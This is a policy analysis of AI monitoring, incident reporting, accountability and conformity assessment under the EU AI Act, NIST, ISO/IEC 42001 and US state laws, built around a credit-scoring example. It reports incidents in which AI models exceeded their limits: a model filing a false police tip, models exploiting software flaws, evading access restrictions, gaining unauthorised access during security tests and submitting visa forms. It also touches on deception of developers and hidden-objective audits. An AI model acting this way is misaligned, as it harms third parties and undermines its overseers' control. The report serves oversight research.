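All these duties assume that organisations know how to monitor an AI system. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, investigated this for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, NIST AI 800-4, sorts monitoring into six categories:

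| Category | What it would mean for the scoring tool |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether it still predicts repayment well |
| Operations | Whether it is available and fast enough |
| Human factors | Whether loan officers understand it and use it properly |
| Security | Whether fraudsters can manipulate it |
| Compliance | Whether it still meets the law and the bank's policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it is cutting some communities off from credit |

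The experts agreed that monitoring is necessary but described few settled ways of doing it. They lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. Several papers in the review reported the same problems. Some experts were also unsure what to do after finding an anomaly, which is a serious problem when the law requires immediate correction. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. A single month's approval rate is easy to misread for this reason.

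Monitoring is also difficult because the people who need information often work for a different company from those who have it. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and a customer may know little about the model's training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to training data samples, and the team without it failed. Companies can't always share more data, because activity logs can contain personal information and suppliers may have promised their business customers confidentiality.

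The report also describes weak incentives for monitoring. Companies under competitive pressure give less priority to oversight and to sharing information that would mainly help others. Monitoring also takes money, computing power and the time of specialists who are hard to hire. EU law gives the software company another reason for caution, because finding a problem may oblige it to correct or recall its product.

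This evidence comes from what practitioners said and wrote, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are. The report also concentrates on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Credit scoring is easier to monitor because a loan has a fairly clear outcome and lenders have compared predicted and actual defaults for decades. A chatbot that advises people on their debts has no such outcome, and two experts might disagree about whether a particular answer was good.

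Monitoring duties should not wait until the methods are mature, because much of the necessary data exists only once a system is in use, and companies have little reason to develop methods that nobody requires. But without a method, a provider can easily satisfy the duty on paper. It could check the overall approval rate every month, report that it was stable and miss a growing problem in group B. Technical standards may eventually help, but the European Parliament reports that by October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

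Until better methods exist, authorities could at least ask providers what their monitoring can detect and what it can't. The scoring tool's plan might state that its monitoring will probably detect a 2-point fall in group B's approval rate within a quarter, but can't measure wrongful refusals without a lending experiment. The Commission could include both questions in its template for monitoring plans. An authority could then see that twelve monthly reports without an alarm are decent evidence about approvals but almost none about the creditworthy people the tool turned away.

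## When an AI system causes harm, who must be told, and how soon?

A provider that finds a fault through monitoring must correct it and, if the fault has done enough harm, report it to an authority. Reporting rules differ in what counts as an incident, what starts the reporting period, how long the provider has and who receives the report. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because an event outside the definition has no deadline.

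### Which events count

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents. The credit-scoring tool is most likely to cause the third outcome. Refusing a loan rarely injures anyone, but a tool that turns away creditworthy people because of their ethnic origin may breach EU discrimination law. The Act doesn't explicitly require the breach to be serious, so on a literal reading one unlawful refusal could be enough. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague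 and industry has widely criticised them.

The European Commission was due to clarify this by August 2025. It published draft guidance and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. But the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal still listed the guidance as under preparation, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. Providers still have some time, since Article 73 probably has no practical effect until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

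A separate EU duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that Article 55 requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. It also includes serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report, such as the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

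California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models and sets a higher threshold. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
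- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Only the last kind of critical safety incident may have to be reported before anyone is hurt.

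New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and its final text largely follows California's definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader and included a model acting without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

NIST's framework sets no minimum severity for the incidents it covers, so an ordinary error can qualify. Govern 4.3 calls for practices that let an organisation identify incidents and share information about them. Manage 4.3 calls for communicating incidents and errors to the relevant AI actors, including affected communities, and for documenting the response. ISO/IEC 42001 also has a control on planning how to tell users about incidents, but leaves the timing to the organisation.

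### Deadlines and recipients

| Regime and event | Deadline | Counted from | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 73:** critical infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | 2 days | Awareness of the incident | Market surveillance authority |
| **Article 73:** death | 10 days | Awareness of the incident | Market surveillance authority |
| **Article 73:** other serious incidents | 15 days | Awareness of the incident | Market surveillance authority |
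| **EU Code of Practice:** critical infrastructure disruption | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| **EU Code of Practice:** serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| **EU Code of Practice:** death | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
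| **EU Code of Practice:** other serious incidents | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| **California SB 53:** critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
| **California SB 53:** imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
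| **New York RAISE Act:** critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **NIST Manage 4.3:** incidents and errors | None | – | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities |

The EU deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

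A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If the scoring tool discriminated against customers of one bank, the software company would normally have 15 days to report it. If the company had sold the same faulty tool to banks in five countries, it might have only two days, despite having more customers to ask and more data to check.

The recipient also depends on the system. For a scoring tool that a bank uses in lending, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The supervisor must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and notify the Commission. Since the Omnibus, some reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. This applies to most high-risk systems whose provider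 also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not to those that banks provide for their own financial services.

Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the people harmed, so the woman in group B whose application the bank refused might never learn that the provider had reported a fault in the tool that scored her.

### Linking the system to the harm

Before the software company can report an incident, it has to connect its tool with a harm at the bank, which holds most of the relevant records. Under Article 26, a bank that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it has to make the Article 73 report itself.

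Slow communication can use up much of the provider's reporting time. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the bank recognises an incident on 1 June but doesn't tell the software company until 11 June. If the bank's knowledge counts, the company has only until 16 June to report. The Act doesn't specify when the deployer's knowledge counts, so the company's sales contract should require the bank to pass on suspected incidents within a day or two, with the relevant logs.

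Even with all the logs, the company may be unable to show that the fault harmed a particular person. In the earlier example, the tool got worse and wrongful refusals in group B rose from 1,200 to 1,600 a year. Nobody can say which of the 1,600 people would have received a loan under the older version. The chance that the deterioration caused any one of these refusals is roughly one in four. The connection is much clearer for the group as a whole, but only if the bank can estimate wrongful refusals.

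The "reasonable likelihood" standard helps because the company doesn't need proof, but the company must also judge whether the refusals broke the law. A practice that disadvantages one ethnic group can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and courts may take years to decide whether it is. A cautious company would report before the legal question was settled, but one worried about lawsuits might persuade itself that the refusals were lawful.

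The duties to report a fault and to fix it can also conflict. Article 20 requires providers to correct a non-compliant system immediately, but Article 73 requires them, during an investigation, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The software company can deal with this by sending a short initial report and keeping an exact copy of the faulty version before it installs the correction.

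### The false tip in Philadelphia

Some failures cause little harm but are still worrying. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that the model falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched "the description" near a named street.

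The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators, and the police did not explain why.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) discusses the case as one of several kinds of unintended behaviour. In other cases, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token. The company describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. It says it briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies and notified each agency.

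The police objected to the tip and also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Hutchinson, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October.

If the event had been reportable, nine days would have met the EU's general deadline and California's, but not New York's 72-hour deadline. Even a one-hour deadline would not have shortened the first 72 days, because the legal deadlines run from awareness, discovery or determination rather than from the event. Counting from the event would punish companies for problems they couldn't reasonably have found, but counting from discovery can reward a company that doesn't look very hard.

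Searching for incidents can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, found three. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed and Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

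### Would the false tip have been reportable?

The tip wasn't reportable under Article 73. The duty covers high-risk systems on the EU market and incidents in member states, and this was a general-purpose model completing test tasks on an American website. If the same thing had happened in Lyon, location would not have been a problem, but the tip would still have had to lead to one of the four outcomes, and a tip in a spam folder doesn't. If the police had wrongly arrested someone because of it, a breach of fundamental rights might have been arguable.

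The Act's exclusion for testing probably wouldn't apply, because it covers testing before a system or model goes on the market, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

The Code of Practice has a broader list of incidents, but a false statement in a public form isn't a serious cybersecurity breach. The unauthorised access in the security tests is much closer to being one. If those cases met the definition, a signatory whose model had systemic risk would have had five days to report them after learning that its model was involved.

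The tip also falls outside SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, no catastrophic risk caused harm, and the model misled the police rather than its developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 may not be a frontier model under the law, which defines one as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The RAISE Act wasn't yet in force, but its test is similar, so the same event in 2027 would probably fall outside it too.

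Under Manage 4.3 of NIST's framework, Anthropic should have told the police about the false tip, because they were affected by it. It eventually did. NIST sets no deadline, so nine days or nine months would have been equally acceptable. Only this framework fits the case, and because it is voluntary, it can't require a company to report by a particular date.

The White House has since announced its own reporting duty, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) linked to Anthropic's disclosures about government systems. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, but the announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. It may also be unclear whether a false form counts as a security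 incident if no system was broken into.

The American and European laws mostly define incidents by their results. If a model sends two false tips and a spam filter catches only one, the model has done the same thing both times, but the consequences could be very different. A threshold based on severe harm is reasonable for deciding when an authority must act within days, but much less useful for learning which failures could cause severe harm later.

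### Should companies report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, whether because of a safeguard or luck. The Philadelphia tip is a fairly mild example. Aydogan describes other near misses, in which one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, 19 in August and one in May. None were processed.

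Near-miss reports are valuable because near misses are more common than serious harm. Suppose one false submission in 500 causes serious harm. An authority that hears only about severe cases would receive its first report after an average of 500 false submissions. With near-miss reporting, it might notice the pattern after five. It could then warn other developers, who may have given their own models the same incomplete instructions.

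Other industries already collect reports of safety problems, including those that hurt nobody. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which has received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. In the United States, medical device makers must report a malfunction, even if it hurt nobody, when a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

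The medical-device test would be a good starting point for AI, but it wouldn't clearly cover a false police tip or a discriminatory credit score. An AI version would need to cover serious breaches of rights, such as wrongful arrest, as well as physical injury.

Wider reporting could produce more reports than anyone can read. The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million medical-device reports a year, many of them incomplete. In Anthropic's large search, a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the second stage found only the four incidents the company already knew about. Sending an authority everything the first scan flagged would be little help. Article 73 requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, which would be unrealistic if thousands arrived each week.

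Confidentiality is another problem, because a detailed report can help attackers repeat the incident. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. This is a strong argument against publishing every report immediately, but it is much less of a concern when reports go to an authority that can keep them secret. California, for example, exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law.

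Of the objections to reporting rules, liability may be the hardest to answer. A nonprofit group sued OpenAI after one of the company's agents allegedly gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, during a security test. OpenAI told Hutchinson that the lawsuit was "completely without merit". According to act legal, the Commission's template for general-purpose models makes clear that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but someone suing the company could still try to use the facts in the report. Companies that search thoroughly for incidents and report them honestly may also look worse than those that do neither.

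Official figures can't yet show how serious these problems are. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. Companies' public disclosures are a poor substitute. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), but a competitor that disclosed none might have safer models, weaker monitoring or a more cautious legal department.

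The case for reporting near misses is convincing if the reports go through a separate channel from reports of urgent incidents. Developers could send a confidential summary every three months, grouping similar events, and still report severe harm within the short deadlines. Each summary should give the dates when events happened and when they were discovered, so that an authority can see which companies take months to notice problems. Authorities should not penalize developers for prompt, honest reporting, but should still be able to penalize them for the harm itself or for failing to fix a known fault.

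A separate rule should cover notifying outsiders affected by an incident, because a quarterly summary to an authority would not have helped the Philadelphia police. A developer that finds its model has submitted false information to a real organisation should have to tell that organisation within a few days, however small the harm seems. The organisation can often judge the harm better than the developer can. In this case, the police had to search their own records to confirm that nobody had acted on the tip.

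## Who is answerable, and who checks?

Accountability for an AI system means that a named party owes a duty, must be able to show that it met the duty, and faces a consequence if it didn't.

Suppose wrongful refusals in group B rise to 16% and nobody acts for a year. If the software company and the bank each assumed that the other was monitoring the figure, nobody was clearly responsible for it. If the company checked every month but kept no results, it can't show that it did. And if a regulator can prove that the company never checked but has no power to act, compliance depends on the company's goodwill.

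| Framework | Who owes the duties | How they show they met them | What happens if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, deployer, importer or distributor | Documents, logs and a signed declaration that authorities can examine | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines |
| NIST framework | Whoever the organisation names | The organisation's own records | Nothing, unless a contract or another law adds a penalty |
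| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management and the people it appoints | Internal audits and, for a certificate, outside ones | The certification body can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate |

Only the AI Act makes all three parts legally binding, and most of them take effect for the scoring tool in December 2027. A company can keep selling without an ISO certificate, so losing one hurts it only if its customers care.

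### Responsibility inside an organisation

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text lists 13 parts, including how and how often the provider tests the system, how it handles data and modifications, and how it deals with authorities. The last is an accountability framework that sets out what management and other staff are responsible for under each of the others.

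The software company's framework might assign one analyst to test every new version on group B, a second person to approve the release and the chief executive to set the 15% limit. The Act doesn't require any one senior person to answer for the whole system, so a company could divide the work until nobody feels responsible for the result. Someone must sign the declaration of conformity with their name and position, but the provider issues it under its sole responsibility, so the company rather than the signatory would normally be fined for a faulty tool.

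The original Act let microenterprises simplify their quality management, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to all small and medium-sized companies. A bank that builds its own tool meets most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in financial services law, but it still has to meet the parts on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting in full.

NIST addresses similar topics more briefly. Govern 2.1 calls for roles and lines of communication to be documented and clear to everyone involved, and Govern 2.2 calls for training for both staff and partners. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk, so executives who approved the 15% limit can't easily blame a junior analyst for it later. Nothing in Article 17 is as direct. But the NIST framework gives nobody outside the company the power to question those executives.

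Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001, on leadership, requires top management to set an AI policy, provide the resources and assign responsibilities, including for reporting back on how well the management system works. Auditors normally interview senior managers about these duties, and are likely to record an unfavourable finding if the chief executive has never seen the AI policy.

### Who owes what in the supply chain?

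The AI Act gives the software company and the bank different duties for the same tool.

| Task | Software company (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance before release | Assesses the tool, signs the declaration and adds the CE marking | None |
| Impact on fundamental rights | Supplies information about known risks | Assesses the impact before first use |
| Human oversight | Designs the tool so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent staff with enough authority |
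| Input data | Specifies what data the tool needs | Makes sure the data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Applicants | No direct duty to inform them | Tells them that it uses a high-risk system and explains decisions on request |

If the software company is based outside the EU, it must first appoint an authorised representative there. A firm that brings the tool into the EU under the foreign company's name is an importer, and a firm that resells it is a distributor. The importer checks that the provider has assessed the tool, written the technical documentation and appointed a representative. The distributor checks mainly for the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions.

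Neither firm has to repeat the tests, so a tool with complete paperwork but a bad error rate could get past both. But both must hold the tool back if they have good reason to think it doesn't comply. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it has to end its contract and tell the authorities.

Under Article 25, the bank takes over the provider's duties in any of these cases:

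- It puts its own name or trademark on the tool. The Act leaves room for a contract that allocates the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies the tool, and the tool remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by using a general text-analysis program to score borrowers.

The software company then stops being the provider of that system, though it normally has to help the bank comply. Since the Omnibus, it can be fined for refusing.

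The third case's wording leaves a gap. Suppose the bank uses the credit-scoring tool, unchanged, to rank job applicants. The third case doesn't literally apply because the tool was already high-risk, and the second requires a change to the system. The bank would breach its duties as a deployer by ignoring the instructions for use, but it might not have to carry out a new assessment for hiring, even though nobody has tested the tool for that purpose. A court could close the gap by treating a new purpose as a change to the system.

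### Conformity assessment before release

The provider must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including the one that covers credit scoring, the provider does this itself under a procedure called internal control, which requires no outside review. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

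Biometrics is the exception, because a provider of facial recognition can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to do assessments. Most of the harmonised standards are still missing, so a biometrics provider would need a notified body if the rules applied today. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law.

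A notified body reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can get full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own adequate tests. It can examine the trained model if other methods aren't enough. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system, and the body must review any change that could affect compliance. It can't have a stake in the system or offer related consultancy, but the provider chooses the notified body and pays for its work.

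### How ISO certification works

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 begins with an audit in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents and decides whether it is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether they follow the procedures. The company has to correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, but a plan to correct a minor one is usually enough.

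The certificate lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit of part of the management system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewal. Auditors work from samples, so they can miss things. If the software company releases twelve versions in three years and the auditor looks at three, a skipped test on group B could easily go unnoticed.

The quality of the certifier matters too. National accreditation bodies check certifiers, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what auditors of AI management systems need to know. But a certifier can sell certificates without accreditation, so the bank should check who accredited the certifier.

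### Inspections, orders and fines

After release, public authorities take over the checking. If a market surveillance authority has good reason to think that the scoring tool presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the tool complies with the Act. If the tool doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. That is very little time to retrain and test a model, so the company may have to switch the tool off before fixing it. If the company does too little, the authority can ban the tool from the national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object to the ban.

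Under Article 82, the authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. If a provider followed every procedure but accepted a 12% wrongful refusal rate, for example, the authority could still order it to reduce the risk.

The Act caps fines for a large company at a fixed amount or a share of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two.

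| Breach | Maximum fine | Limit with €1 billion turnover | Limit for a small company with €8 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €70 million | €560,000 |
| Most duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors | €15 million or 3% | €30 million | €240,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million | €80,000 |

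When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the company reported it. A company that reports a problem itself should therefore pay less than one that waits for an inspector to find it.

The list of breaches subject to the €15 million limit omits two duties that matter to borrowers: carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment and honouring the right to an explanation. A bank that ignores either duty faces whatever penalty its member state has set. Member states must set penalties for any breach of the Act, but these could be much lower in one country than in another.

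### The AI Office's wider role

The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions to this first kind include critical infrastructure and systems that banks provide for their own financial services. The second is systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

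For these systems, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and make a company's promises legally binding. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. It can also fine companies for breaches not on the list that national authorities use, and it must publish its decisions and name the companies. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

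This can split the supervision of a single tool between two authorities. If a model developer sold the bank a scoring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while the national financial supervisor would normally supervise the bank. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, but may wait four months to hear whether the office will do so.

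The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

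### How ready are the national authorities?

By August 2025, every member state had to have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the notified bodies. Many missed the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. By 17 June, nine had designated both kinds of authority, 12 had made some progress and six had designated none, according to a count by artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026).

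CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much more reassuring figure. The law firm concludes from an initial EU list that member states did notify their authorities. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but CMS expects the final list to include many existing regulators, such as those for data protection and insurance. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence that any of them has hired people who can test a model.

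Credit scoring is probably easier to oversee than most listed uses because financial supervisors already have staff who examine lending models, although they know more about losses than about discrimination. An authority that has never inspected hiring software has more to learn. The first high-risk duties begin in December 2027, which gives all of these authorities enough time to recruit a small team but not to gain much experience.

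### What can a refused applicant do?

The woman in group B should know that a high-risk system helped to assess her, because the bank has to tell applicants. She can then request an explanation under Article 86. It must be clear and meaningful, so "Your score was too low" probably wouldn't be enough. Learning that her short credit history counted heavily against her would give her something to dispute.

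Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and for loans it often does. Under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers assessed by automated processing can ask for human intervention, including an explanation, a chance to give their own view and a review of the decision. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under data-protection law if the lender relies heavily on the score. These rights are more useful to a borrower than Article 86, which doesn't require the lender to reconsider its decision.

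She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, as can anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act doesn't require it to decide her case. Some countries may have no authority to receive it. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. For systems under the AI Office, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has opened an online complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

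An equality body may be able to help her more. If the documents are not enough to show whether the tool discriminates, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the tool, which could reveal a pattern that her own refusal can't show.

The EU AI Act doesn't give compensation to someone who is refused a loan. The applicant could sue under discrimination law, and a consumer organisation could bring a collective action over a breach of the Act. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't cover the cost of the refusal.

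Her remedy under NIST's framework would be the appeal channel that it encourages the bank to set up. An appeal might be the quickest way to get the decision changed, but the bank can close the channel whenever it likes. If the software company has an ISO certificate, she could complain to the certification body, which can look into the company's procedures but can't overturn the bank's refusal.

### Should providers assess themselves?

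Internal control lets the software company choose the metric, set the limit, run the test and declare that its system passed. The company loses sales while it delays release, so it has a reason to judge its own results leniently. Honest developers can also miss problems in their own work. NIST's Measure 1.3 calls for assessors from outside the development team, but the EU's internal control procedure doesn't require them. In 2021, the EU's data-protection authorities argued that outside bodies should generally assess high-risk systems before release.

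One objection to requiring outside certification is that there aren't enough qualified assessors. The European Union says compliance has been harder than expected partly because national conformity assessment systems were set up late. The Omnibus also lets notified bodies for some regulated products assess the AI in those products for 18 months before the bodies need a separate designation. If every hiring, education and credit tool needed a certificate as well, good products could wait years for one.

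Cost is a weaker argument against verification when a tool is widely used. When the Commission proposed the AI Act, it estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 per system. That may be too low if the provider retrains the tool every quarter, but even several times that amount would be small for a tool that scores 100,000 people a year.

Outside assessment can also fail. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland had relied largely on what PIP showed it. An assessor of AI systems could make the same mistake by reading test reports without running any tests.

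Defenders of self-assessment also point to later inspection, since a company that lies in its declaration risks a fine and a ban. How well this deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an authority inspects one scoring tool in 50 each year and always fines violators the maximum. For the small company with a turnover of €8 million, the expected fine for breaking the rules is 2% of €240,000, or €4,800 a year, which is less than many data scientists earn in a month. A ban would cost much more, but the company may still decide to take the risk. Inspection also comes too late for applicants the company has already wrongly refused loans.

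The shortage of assessors justifies a slow start, but not permanent self-assessment for tools that affect so many people. The Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III areas without new legislation, after considering how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It could begin with tools that score large numbers of people, and require an outside body only to rerun the main tests on data the provider hasn't seen. New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, so a narrow check is at least possible. Rerunning the tests would require far fewer assessors than full certification and would check the 12% figure directly.

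## How are these duties applied to general-purpose and frontier models?

The developer of a language model can't list most of its uses in advance, let alone test them all. Customers use the same model to draft letters, write software, answer medical questions and read payslips. By contrast, a provider can test a credit-scoring tool thoroughly because the tool does one job, and the provider knows roughly who will apply for loans and what a wrong answer looks like.

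### Why rules based on purpose fit badly

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter that, according to the European Parliament, regulates these models by their capabilities, while the rest of the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose.

Suppose the software company rebuilds its scoring tool on another developer's language model, which extracts applicants' income from their bank statements. If the model often misreads statements from the foreign banks that many people in group B use, the software company may notice, but it can't retrain the model or inspect its training data. Thousands of other companies that use the model may have to discover the same fault for themselves. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* connects the versatility of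 such models with the question of who should be accountable.

EU lawmakers added duties for the model's developer and kept the existing ones. The software company is still the provider of a high-risk system and has to test the finished tool on group B. This makes sense because the developer understands the model but knows nothing about the bank's applicants.

A company that adapts someone else's model can also become a provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand loan applications uses far less.

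### Article 53: duties for every general-purpose model

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video from a prompt, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives its provider four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, for the AI Office and national authorities to request
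- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template

The second duty matters most to the software company. If the developer has never tested the model on bank statements, its documentation should at least make the limits of its testing clear, so the software company knows it has to do that testing itself.

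Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

### Article 55 and the 10²⁵ threshold

A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through the products built on those models. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

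The law firm Steptoe explains that a model can enter this class in two ways. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Its criteria, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

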